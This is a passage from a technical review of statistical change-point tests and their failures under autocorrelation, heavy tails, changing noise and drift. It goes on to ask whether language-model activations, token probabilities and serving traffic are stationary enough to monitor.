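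This version's weakness is that it assumes a single change. Heinrichs and Mies (2026), in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, simulated records with jumps and added noise whose standard deviation was half the size of the largest jump. Shao and Zhang's test found a single jump in every record of 100 independent values. When there were three jumps, it found a change in no record of 500 values, because the other jumps inflate the denominator. *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) extends self-normalisation to data that arrive one value at a time.

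### Too few lags, and coefficients near one

A filter of too low an order leaves some autocorrelation behind. Suppose the series is AR(2) with second coefficient $a_2$ and the analyst fits an AR(1) model. In a long record, the long-run variance of the residuals is then

$$\frac{1+a_2}{1-a_2}$$

times their ordinary variance. If $a_2$ is 0.4, the factor is 2.3 and a nominal 5% test for a mean shift at a fixed time raises false alarms 20% of the time. If $a_2$ is −0.4, the rate falls to 0.3% and the test loses power. The error can therefore go either way, and the analyst can predict its direction from the correlations left in the residuals.

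Adding lags repairs this, and AR($p$)-FOCuS lost little power when its order was set slightly too high. Adding many coefficients is riskier when the coefficients may also change. In the simulations of *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025), the standard test based on the largest score over all change times gave too many false alarms with 250 and 500 observations, and the excess grew with the number of parameters. Correcting for the number of parameters removed much of the excess.

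Coefficients near 1 can raise the false alarm rate even when the order is right, because least squares tends to underestimate them. By a standard approximation, the estimate of an AR(1) coefficient $a$ from $N$ values with an unknown mean is too low by $(1+3a)/N$ on average. With 100 values and a true coefficient of 0.95, a typical estimate is 0.91. The residuals then have about three times the correct long-run variance, and the 5% test raises false alarms about 26% of the time. With 1,000 values, the estimate is too low by only 0.004 on average.

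Tests for a change in the coefficients have a similar problem. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that their false alarm rates can be wrong when the data are strongly autocorrelated. O'Reilly and Whelan, in *Testing parameter stability*, found too many false alarms in autoregressive models for two reasons, high persistence and noise whose variance changes. They brought the rate close to its intended value with a wild bootstrap, which works as follows:

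1. Fit the autoregressive model with no change and compute its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a random sign, and leave it at its original time.
3. Build an artificial series from these residuals and the fitted coefficients, and compute the test statistic on it.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the statistics as the threshold.

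Each residual keeps its position, so noisy periods of the record stay noisy in the artificial series. The method still assumes that the model order is right and that the residuals are unpredictable. It also uses the fitted coefficients, so a large error in them carries over to the threshold. Detection takes longer wherever the textbook threshold was too low, because the method sets a higher one.

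### Long memory

Correlations decay exponentially in an autoregressive process, but in a long-memory process they decay as a power of the separation $h$, approximately as $h^{2d-1}$, where $d$ lies between 0 and 0.5. With $d=0.45$, values 1,000 steps apart are still about half as correlated as neighbouring values. The sum of these correlations is infinite, so the long-run variance is not finite. For this $d$, the variance of an average of $m$ values falls as $m^{-0.1}$ instead of $m^{-1}$, so going from 100 values to 10,000 reduces the standard error by only a fifth.

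A stationary series with long memory stays above its mean for long periods, then below it, so its level appears to have shifted. In a simulation in the *memochange-Tutorial*, which documents a software package, a standard 5% test for a mean shift raised false alarms in 5.6% of series with short memory and 99.2% of series with $d=0.45$. The false alarm rate rises with the length of the record, because the gap between the true and the assumed standard error widens.

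Wenger, Leschinski and Sibbertsen, in *Change-in-Mean Tests in Long-memory Time Series*, divide the repaired tests into those that use a suitable estimate of the variance and those that use self-normalisation. Both kinds allow for slow wandering and so need stronger evidence of a shift. If the memory is in fact short, this allowance is far too large. *Change-point tests under local alternatives for long-range dependent processes* (2015) applied long-memory tests to ordinary AR(1) series. In theory, the test statistics then shrink towards zero when nothing changes, and only a large change can trigger the tests. Two tests that had performed almost identically under long memory also performed differently on these series. In one case, one detected 37% of the shifts and the other 68%.

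It would help to know whether a series has long memory or has short memory with changes in mean, but each can be mistaken for the other. According to *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, most tests for long memory also reject short memory when a short-memory series has change points. *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean* (2018) reports that a smooth trend can have the same effect. The test in the first paper takes a short-memory series with one change as its null hypothesis. It locates the most likely change, then checks the data on either side for another. Short-memory data should look steady on each side of the real change, whereas long-memory data will still appear to shift. The test assumes at most one change, so a short-memory series with several real jumps could be mistaken for one with long memory. It also needs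 a complete record, so it can't be used as a fast alarm.

### Heavy tails

The chi-squared threshold for a finished record remains usable when the noise is not normal, because each estimate averages many values. In a detector that examines recent data, a single extreme residual can trigger a false alarm. A residual six standard deviations from zero gives a doubled log-likelihood ratio of 36, which exceeds every monitoring threshold given so far. Residuals at least this large occur about once in 500 million observations if the noise is normal, but about once in 1,750 if it follows a $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance.

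Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated noise of this kind in complete records. The extra false alarms occurred mainly at candidate times near the start or end of a record, where one of the two segments is short. Requiring at least 25 values in each segment reduced the number of extra false alarms. On a stream, the same rule would delay every alarm by at least 25 observations.

A robust likelihood limits how much evidence a single observation can supply. With normal noise, a residual $r$ adds $r-\tfrac12$ to the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of 1, so a residual of 6 adds 5.5. Under the $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, it adds

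$$3\ln\frac{1+r^2/5}{1+(r-1)^2/5}$$

This is 1.2 for a residual of 2 but only 0.9 for a residual of 6, because a value that extreme is nearly as easy to explain without a shift as with one. The detector no longer responds to isolated outliers, but it also can't respond to a large jump at the first observation.

Using ranks achieves something similar without assuming a specific distribution. The Wilcoxon statistic in the 2013 paper compares each value before the candidate time with each value after it and counts the pairs in which the later value is higher. An outlier therefore counts no more than any other value of the same rank. By standard theory for independent data, this test needs about 5% more observations than a comparison of averages when the noise is normal, but only about half as many when the noise follows a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. The test still needs a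 correction for autocorrelation. Without one, it raised false alarms in 82% of the series with normal noise and a coefficient of 0.8.

Outliers can also affect a robust test through its variance estimate. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) studies series in which the size of the noise depends on past values, so the effect of one outlier spreads to later times. Large outliers can make the variance estimate too low, even when the fitted parameters are robust. To correct this, the paper self-normalises the robust test.

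### Noise that changes in size

*Inference for modulated stationary processes* (2013) points out that a change in the noise variance can trigger a test meant to detect changes in the mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the first 90% of a record and 3 for the rest, while the mean stays the same. The average of the last tenth is then much less precise than a pooled variance estimate implies, so a 5% test for a mean shift at the 90% mark raises a false alarm 36% of the time. If the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1 instead, the false alarm rate is about three in 100,000 and the test misses all but large shifts.

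Shao and Zhang's self-normalisation doesn't solve this problem, because a single unknown scale no longer describes the noise. Heinrichs and Mies explain that where the noise variance is four times as large, the running total of the data behaves as if time were passing four times as fast. This uneven time affects the numerator and denominator of the test statistic differently, so their ratio has no fixed distribution.

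Heinrichs and Mies's own test uses the running total, which follows a straight line, apart from noise, if the mean is constant. The numerator of the statistic is the largest distance between the running total and the best-fitting line. The denominator is the largest distance after allowing the line to break in $k$ places, and the test compares several values of $k$. A large ratio means that the breaks improve the fit considerably. To set a threshold, Heinrichs and Mies replace the broken lines with curves made of a fixed number of rising or falling pieces. Stretching time doesn't change whether a piece rises or falls, so in long records the threshold holds for any pattern of noise variance.

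They compared this test with Shao and Zhang's, a block bootstrap, and a test based on an estimated long-run variance. The bootstrap, which Zhou proposed in 2013, generates artificial records by applying random multipliers to blocks of the data, keeping each block in its place. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated records in which each test raised a false alarm, at a nominal rate of 5%. The noise is autocorrelated in every row except the first.

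| Noise | Values | Heinrichs and Mies | Shao and Zhang | Bootstrap | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and independent | 500 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Steady | 500 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| Standard deviation triples gradually | 500 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Nearly all in the last tenth | 500 | 2.4 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 82.6 |
| Nearly all in the last tenth | 100 | 95.2 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 81.4 |

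The bootstrap works reasonably well when the noise changes moderately. The new test controls false alarms in every row with 500 values, but it fails badly with 100 values when nearly all the noise is at the end. That extreme case is artificial, but a monitored system that is quiet until an incident would resemble it.

Because the new test is conservative, it can also detect fewer jumps than the bootstrap. With 100 independent values, steady noise and one jump of two standard deviations, it detected 76% of the jumps and the bootstrap detected 99%. With 200 values the difference disappeared. The new test cannot reliably detect a smooth drift, however long the record, because adding a few breaks to the line does not make it fit a curve.

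*Nuisance Parameters Free Changepoint Detection in Non-stationary Series* (2018) combines self-normalised statistics with a wild bootstrap. The method in *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (2025) raised almost no false alarms in Heinrichs and Mies's simulations, but with 200 independent values and steady noise it detected only 8% of the same jumps. According to the 2025 paper, when the noise level varies, some earlier tests check only whether the ratio of the mean to the noise level stays constant. Such a test can report a change in a constant mean because the noise grew.

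### Daily cycles and slow drift

Even a small daily cycle can cause false alarms in a stream with many observations per day. Suppose an operator records one value per minute with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the mean follows a daily sine wave of amplitude 0.2. The averages of the high and low halves of the day differ by 0.25, which is 4.8 standard errors, so a 5% test on that day's data would almost always report a change. Over whole days the cycle averages to zero, but it still adds to the estimated noise variance. With an amplitude of 2 the variance triples, and a shift has to be 1.7 times as large to be equally detectable.

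The operator can estimate the average for each minute of the day from a reference period and subtract it. This assumes that the cycle keeps its shape, and estimating it well may take a few weeks of data. Subtracting yesterday's value at the same minute needs less history, but it doubles the noise variance, which roughly doubles the detection delay. A permanent shift also disappears from the differences after a day.

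Slow drift can trigger a detector that looks for a shift of unknown size in residuals with a known mean. If the mean drifts steadily by one standard deviation per 100,000 observations, then, ignoring noise, the doubled log-likelihood ratio reaches 30 after about 10,000 observations, or about a week at one observation per minute. By then the mean has moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a real change but one that few operators would want to be alerted to.

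One repair is to ignore changes below a chosen size. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 tends to fall as long as the mean stays below 0.25, so it would tolerate this drift for months if the drift stopped below that level, though its false alarm rate rises as the mean approaches it. Testing within a short window also helps, and Ellens and colleagues mention the weaker need for stationarity as an advantage of their windows. A third repair is to continually re-estimate the mean of the no-change model so that it follows the drift. All three delay the detection of a fault that develops gradually, and re-estimating the mean may hide the fault completely.

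### Tests by betting

The repairs so far replace one model of the noise with a more flexible one. Tests by betting need only a statement about the average of the next observation. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each observation, chooses a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Wealth then evolves as

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda_t r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the return on the bet and $\lambda_t$ sets its size. The rules require that wealth never becomes negative and that, if nothing has changed, the expected return given the past is zero or less. The gambler can use any strategy that relies only on past data.

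The false alarm probability $p$ is the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ when nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, it is at most $\alpha$. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. No bet has a positive expected gain, so expected wealth at that point is at most £1. It is also at least $p/\alpha$, so $p\le\alpha$. This bound covers all times together, so an operator can check after every observation without raising the false alarm probability above $\alpha$.

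A gambler who starts long before the change may have little money left when it comes. The remedy is the one in the earlier argument about the CUSUM, to stake a new £1 at every step. The total wealth of these games follows the recursion

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t)$$

and an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $A$ gives an average run length of at least $A$.

For example, suppose users correct 10% of a system's answers. Let $r_t$ be 0.9 for a corrected answer and −0.1 for any other, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. A correction multiplies wealth by 1.45 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.95, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the correction rate rises to 30%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.076 per answer, and a detector with an average run length of 1,000 takes about 91 answers to raise an alarm. A gambler who knew the new rate would choose $\lambda=2.2$. The multipliers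 would then equal the likelihood ratios, and the delay would be about 45 answers. Not knowing the new rate therefore lengthens the delay but leaves the false alarm guarantee unchanged.

The guarantee still requires each bet to have zero expected return given the past. In the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9, a gambler who has just seen a high value can profit by betting that the next one will also be high, even though nothing has changed. Betting on the residuals of a fitted model prevents this only if the model is right.

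Conformal tests have a related limitation because they assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. They rank how unusual each new observation is among earlier ones. Under exchangeability, all ranks are equally likely, so betting on them yields no expected profit. A stationary autoregressive series is not exchangeable, so a conformal test can reject exchangeability even when the series' distribution has not changed. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops, and recommends newer conformal methods for dependent or shifting data instead of the classical ones.

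A betting test also rejects its null hypothesis when the inputs drift harmlessly. Suppose more users begin to ask about tax law, where corrections have always been common, and the overall correction rate rises from 10% to 15%. The log of the gambler's wealth then grows by an average of 0.012 per answer, and an alarm comes after about 570 answers. This alarm is consistent with the guarantee, because the hypothesis of a constant 10% rate is false. To avoid it, the operator has to bet against a different hypothesis, such as an unchanged correction rate for each type of question. This requires knowing the old rate for every type, which is impossible for new types.

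### Betting on text and images

In most applications the expected return is unknown as well. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a calibration set of $m$ examples collected before monitoring starts. At each step, the gambler guesses when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell the data before that time from the data after it. The return is the classifier's score for the next observation minus its average score on the calibration set. The gambler must not use the calibration set to choose the classifier. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the average run length is at least its target as $m$ tends to infinity.

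They tested the method with $m=30$ on four kinds of shift:

- restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%
- bird photographs in which the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%
- bird photographs in which the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%
- clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, with doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a model update in February 2026.

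The adaptive gamblers differed in how they represented the data. One used embeddings, lists of numbers a neural network assigns to texts or images, and another used 32 features learned from those embeddings. A third used a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seemed to be changing. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the embedding and question-based gamblers. For comparison, conformal monitors followed directions fixed in advance, including one based on a written description of the true shift.

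On the reviews, the question-based gambler was the fastest of these and only slightly slower than a monitor that used the true difference between the old and new data. Its questions soon focused on ambiance. The monitor with a written description of the shift was surprisingly slow, because the description matched the right direction among the embeddings poorly. The ensemble was fastest on the photographs. On the clinical notes, the ensemble and the embedding gambler were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes, not just one or two features.

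The evidence on false alarms is less complete. In simulations with $m$ from 10 to 1,000, the average run length fell short of its target only with 10 calibration examples and a target of 10,000. Results on unchanging streams of reviews and photographs were also consistent with the targets. Zhou and colleagues did not run the question-based gambler on unchanging streams. They argue that the other gamblers' results carry over to it, because the language model affects only the choice of features, which it makes from past data. They report no check on unchanging streams of clinical notes with any gambler. They also built every stream by drawing examples at random from a pool of old data and a pool of new data. This makes the observations nearly independent, so the results don't show how autocorrelation, daily cycles or drift would affect the false alarm rate.

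An average run length can also hide the effect of an unlucky calibration set. Suppose the classifier is fixed, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 (as in one of the simulations), and the 30 calibration scores average one standard error too low. About one set in six is at least this low. With $\lambda=0.5$, wealth then typically grows by 1.4% per observation when nothing has changed, so a detector with a target average run length of 10,000 would raise a false alarm after a few hundred observations. Calibration sets that average too high produce extremely long runs, which keep the average run length high. The problem may be smaller for a classifier that keeps changing, but a long-running service would be safer with more than 30 calibration examples.

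The clinical example also shows that a detected change need not be harmful. The question-based gambler detected a drop in the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical content, and many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes. This kind of explanation costs more than an embedding score, with median language model fees per stream of \$13.59 for the clinical notes and \$2.26 for the reviews. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same. If its provider replaces it without notice, the answers can shift and the gambler can win even though the notes have not changed.

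## Are the activations and outputs of a language model stationary?

A language model's activations need not be stationary, even though the model applies the same weights at every token. An autoregressive process also follows a fixed rule, but it settles into steady behaviour only because the effect of each random number dies away. In a language model, the context grows with every token, and the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on earlier ones, can give the first word of a text as much weight as the latest. The analyst therefore has to measure the statistics of the activations rather than assume they are constant.

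### Activations along a text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) made such measurements on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small language models with public weights. They ran both models on passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded the activations at each position. The models processed existing text rather than writing their own, so the results may not carry over exactly to generated responses.

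The first measurement was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. Lubana and colleagues scaled every activation vector to length 1 and took the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_M$ at the same position $t$ in $M$ different texts. The dimension is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine similarity between pairs:

$$d(t) = \frac{M^2-M}{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2}$$

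Vectors spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions have a dimension of about $k$. In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position. For comparison, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the same vectors but makes all positions statistically alike. The dimension of this stationary surrogate stayed nearly constant.

They interpret the rise in dimension as a growing number of concepts in the activations. It could also occur because a component shared by all texts is shrinking. If half of each vector's squared length lies along one shared direction, the dimension cannot exceed 4, however widely the rest is spread. If that share falls to 40%, the limit rises to 6.25. The activations are non-stationary either way, but a monitor would detect growing variance in the first case and a drifting mean in the second.

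The second measurement was the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary series, the similarity at a given lag would be the same throughout the text, but here it varied noticeably with position. The surrogate replaces the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions, so it can't show how much variation chance alone would produce. The rise in dimension is therefore stronger evidence against stationarity.

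Both measurements concern whole activation vectors. A projection onto a fixed direction can be stationary even when the full vector is not, so an analyst has to check the direction being monitored. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that meaning tends to change smoothly along a text, whereas many features that existing tools extract are specific to single tokens. A direction that tracks the topic would probably be harder to monitor, because its autoregressive coefficient would be close to 1 and therefore hard to estimate from a short response.

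### Explained by the context, but not forecast

Lubana and colleagues also approximated each activation by the closest weighted sum of the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the activations.

That does not mean an autoregressive model would predict 80% of the variance. The projection fits new weights at every token using the current activation, whereas an autoregressive model has to predict each activation from earlier ones with fixed coefficients. In one dimension, for example, multiplying the previous value by a suitable number gives the current value exactly, even if the series is pure noise. The projection then explains 100% of the variance, although none of it is predictable.

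Something similar happens with longer vectors. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would account for 22% of a random vector. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, which raises the percentage. If they were spread evenly over 600 directions, 500 independent activations would account for 83% of the next one, even if the order of the tokens had no effect.

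The projection can also understate how predictable a series is. Suppose each activation is the previous one rotated by 90 degrees. A vector autoregressive model with one lag would predict each activation perfectly, but projecting it onto the previous activation would explain nothing, because the two are perpendicular. To find out how well an autoregressive model predicts, an analyst has to fit it on some texts and measure its residual variance on others.

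### A predictable part and a novel part

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting activations, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. Lubana and colleagues show that its standard training objective treats tokens as independent. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in three steps:

1. An attention module compares the current activation with each earlier one and forms a weighted average of the earlier ones in the learned feature space. This is the predictable component.
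2. The method subtracts the predictable component from the current activation.
3. A sparse autoencoder approximates the remainder with a few features, which form the novel component.

They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, the predictable component supplied about 80% of the length of the reconstructed vector but explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel component explained 66%. A slowly changing background therefore makes up most of an activation's size, even though the novel component accounts for most of the variation between tokens.

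The novel component resembles an autoregressive residual, but there are important differences.

| | Autoregressive residual | Novel component |
|---|---|---|
| Information used in the prediction | Past values only | Past values and the current one |
| Weights on the past | Fixed for the whole record | New at every token |
| What is left | Everything the model failed to predict | A sparse approximation of the remainder |
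| Independence over time | Follows if the model is right | An assumption built into the training |

The test of Rudoy and colleagues requires independent noise with constant variance. Lubana and colleagues assume that the novel features are independent and identically distributed, but acknowledge that this may be false. Their results only partly support the assumption, because the method seems to remove most of the slow variation but perhaps not all of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the novel features had a similarity of 0.19 to the slowly varying part of the activations, compared with 0.75 for the predictable features. Lubana and colleagues did not test whether the variance of the novel component stays constant along a text.

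The attention module can also adapt to a change, which is a more serious problem for change detection. Suppose the activations shift to a new level and stay there. With an autoregressive model, a small part of the shift remains in every later residual, so evidence keeps accumulating. The attention module, however, can put most of its weight on tokens after the shift and predict the new level almost perfectly. The novel component would then be unusual for only a few tokens, and the likelihood ratio would accumulate little evidence.

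The split also depends on the layer. Lubana and colleagues took their main results from layers about halfway through each model. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable component no longer dominated. They suggest that tools that assume independence may suit late layers better than middle ones. If so, late layers would also be easier to monitor.

### Extreme values

Sparse features are far from normally distributed. Suppose a feature is zero on 99% of tokens and follows a normal distribution on the other 1%. When active, its typical size is ten times its overall standard deviation. Its kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur, is 300, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

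In many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a few coordinates of the raw activations take values hundreds of times larger than the rest, often at the first token or at punctuation. A projection that gives such a coordinate even a small weight will have extreme values too. Such large coordinates also affect cosine similarities, because a few of them can determine the direction of the whole vector.

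Token log-probabilities also contain outliers. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 98% and another 2%. It picks the less likely word once in 50 such choices on average, and the log-probability is then seven standard deviations below its mean. A detector that assumes normal noise would raise an alarm at one such value under every threshold discussed so far, so a detector for this series needs to use ranks or a robust likelihood.

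### Probabilities along a response

A language model's uncertainty about its next token also changes with position. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this uncertainty by the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories.

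In most cases, the branching factor fell as the response went on. It also fell when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the fall does not depend on meaningful content. Models trained to follow instructions began with much lower values than the base models they came from, in some cases 1.2 instead of 12. Yang and colleagues describe generation as "neither stationary nor ergodic". In an ergodic process, averages over one long response would approach averages over many responses. Without this property, an analyst can't assume that a noise level estimated from other responses applies to the one being tested.

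The direction of the trend may depend on the model and the sampling method. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that entropy per token rises as generation continues, and attributes the rise to accumulating errors. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together had 90% of the probability, and this may have prevented some of those errors. An operator would have to measure the trend for each combination of model and sampling settings.

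Even a weak trend can cause many false alarms. Suppose the average entropy falls steadily by half a standard deviation over a response of 120 tokens, with independent noise. The averages of the two halves then differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, and a test at the 5% level for a shift at the midpoint gives a false alarm 28% of the time. If the same fall is spread over 1,000 tokens, the rate is 98%.

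One statistic derived from the probabilities avoids the trend in the mean. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the distribution from which the model draws token $y_t$, and define

$$d_t = -\ln p(y_t) - H_t$$

Entropy is the expected value of $-\ln p(y_t)$, so $d_t$, which is $-\ln p(y_t)$ minus the entropy, has mean zero given everything before it, at any position and on any topic. For a choice between tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, $d_t$ is −0.22 for the likelier token and 1.98 for the other, and these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. Yang and colleagues rely on a related theorem, that the average of $d_t$ approaches zero in long responses even without stationarity.

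With suitably small bets, $d_t$ could therefore serve as the return in a betting test. The variance of $d_t$ changes with the entropy, but the betting guarantee doesn't require constant variance. The test could detect that a service was sampling from a different distribution than the one it reported, but not that a statement was invented, because the model also samples the tokens of an invented statement from its own distribution.

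### Changes of content and changes of system

Xie's notation helps to separate ordinary changes from changes in the system. At stage $t$, the response $R_t$ to a prompt $P_t$ follows a distribution $Q_t$, which depends on the prompt and the earlier interactions:

$$R_t \mid P_t, \text{history} \sim Q_t$$

Xie lets the rule $Q_t$ reflect the model, the sampling rule and the retrieval system. A system change alters $Q_t$, while an ordinary change alters only the prompts or the history.

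The weights and software normally stay fixed within a single response, so almost any change point there is a change of content. It may be the start of a hallucination, but several kinds of harmless content also produce changes that a test could detect. A significant likelihood ratio therefore can't by itself distinguish an invented passage from a new topic.

**New events and speakers.** Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 short stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable features were much more similar for tokens within the same event than for tokens from different events. In 1,000 recorded conversations, these features also separated the user's words from the assistant's. A test on such features could raise an alarm at each new event or change of speaker.

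**Unexpected text.** Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor rose sharply there and then fell again. They also gave models a task, a partial plan and one message of feedback from the environment. The branching factor was higher after feedback that disrupted the plan or was random noise than after feedback that matched expectations. The effect was smaller in models with more instruction training. A surprising tool result or a long quotation would probably have a similar effect.

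Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. Each prompt had 30 examples, and the rule linking inputs to answers changed partway through, after the twelfth example in the tests. The prediction error jumped at the change and then fell as the models adapted, with no change in their weights.

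In Dudley and colleagues' training data, the rule always changed between the 10th and 20th examples. Models that were not given the exact time of the change made larger errors before it than a model that was, because they had learned to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed. Training can therefore make a model's behaviour depend on position even while its input follows a constant rule.

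Adaptation can also be gradual. Lubana and colleagues gave models a random walk of up to 500 tokens over a three-by-three grid of unrelated words. After enough steps, the activations for the words took on the layout of the grid. A test for a single jump could flag this slow reorganisation as an abrupt change.

### Traffic that changes by the hour

Across requests, the main ordinary change is in who is asking and what they want. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service over four months. Across three periods within a day, the average input length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 and the average output length by up to 1.46. For one model, inputs were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, but outputs were 18% shorter. A few large clients caused most of the irregular shifts, while most other clients' behaviour was stable.

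*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found both cycles and drift in 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic followed daily and weekly cycles throughout the year. Over the same period, inputs grew longer, outputs grew shorter, and the number of models used each day rose from under 100 to over 400 before falling back. A reference period of a few weeks could capture the cycles but not the drift.

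Topics change as well. In its June report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of winter holidays.

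A shift in what users ask about can trigger an alarm on its own. Suppose users correct 14% of answers to work questions and 6% of answers to personal ones. If these rates stay the same but the share of personal questions rises from 35% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, the overall correction rate falls from 11.2% to 10%. With 10,000 answers each day, a test at the 5% significance level would report a change 79% of the time.

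The operator can test each type of request separately or combine the rates for all types using fixed weights. Both methods work only if the requests within each type are similar enough. Dividing requests by device may help. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the leading topic on mobile phones at every hour and in every month.

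The time of day could also affect the system itself, for example if a provider switched to a cheaper version of a model when its servers were busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for such an effect in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* by giving a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly rhythms, and suggest server load as a possible cause.

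Little of the variation they report could come from a real rhythm. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of about 0.0068 by chance alone. The six peaks they identified have a combined power of 0.0014. If this is 20.3% of the total, the total variance is 0.0069, barely more than chance would produce. A search over dozens of frequencies can easily find several peaks in pure noise, just as a search over change times finds apparent jumps. With a 95% threshold applied to each frequency separately, one in 20 would pass by chance.

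*GardenBench* (2026) tests many models on the same tasks every day. Over two weeks in August 2026, accuracy was fairly steady for some models and fluctuated markedly for others, but no model showed a consistent trend. Some fluctuation is inevitable when models pick tokens at random. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the daily score could have a standard deviation of up to 4.6 percentage points even if the model doesn't change.

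### Matching positions and averaging responses

Two partial cures are available to an operator with many responses. The first compares each value only with values at the same position in reference responses:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - m_t}{s_t}$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation at position $t$. The second method averages the measurements over each batch of responses and monitors the averages. The table shows how each method affects the main sources of non-stationarity.

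| Source | Matching positions | Averaging over batches |
|---|---|---|
| Trend shared by all responses | Removes it | Turns it into a constant if response lengths stay the same |
| Autocorrelation that depends on position | Leaves it | Makes it irrelevant to a test on batch averages |
| New topic or tool result within a response | Leaves it | Shrinks it as the batch grows |
| Extreme single values | Leaves most of them | Shrinks them as the batch grows |
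| Change in users or topics | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Change in the model or its software | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Matching positions can't remove the changing autocorrelation, because rescaling each position doesn't change correlations. The operator could also estimate a separate autoregressive coefficient for each position, but this requires more reference data. Yang and colleagues used a form of matching to compare models that write long chains of reasoning with models that answer directly. The reasoning models had lower branching factors even at equal lengths, so their longer responses can't fully explain the difference.

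A token's position can be measured from the start of the response or from the start of the prompt. In the traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, so the tenth token of one response may follow a thousand times as much text as the tenth token of another. Matching responses on prompt length as well as position would make the comparison fairer but leave fewer reference responses for each comparison.

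Late positions also have little data. Xiang and colleagues found that output lengths usually follow an exponential distribution closely. Under that distribution, if the average response has 120 tokens, only about one in 150 reaches token 600, so an operator who wants 100 reference values there needs about 15,000 responses. Responses that long may also answer different kinds of question than shorter ones, in which case the average at token 600 reflects the type of request as well as the position.

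Averaging works best when responses are independent, but a news story or a large client's batch of similar requests can make them correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01 between responses, the standard error of the average of 1,000 responses is 3.3 times what it would be if they were independent. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a 55% rate if it ignored this correlation. Averaging more responses does not help, because the variation they share does not average out.

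Averaging also makes changes within a single response hard to detect. A shift of two standard deviations that lasts for half of one response moves the average of a batch of 100 responses by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. An operator can therefore use averages to look for a faulty update, but not to catch an invented passage while the model is writing it. Even for updates, the operator has to keep the mix of requests constant, by comparing similar requests or repeating a fixed set of test prompts.

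## How well do these detectors work within a single response?

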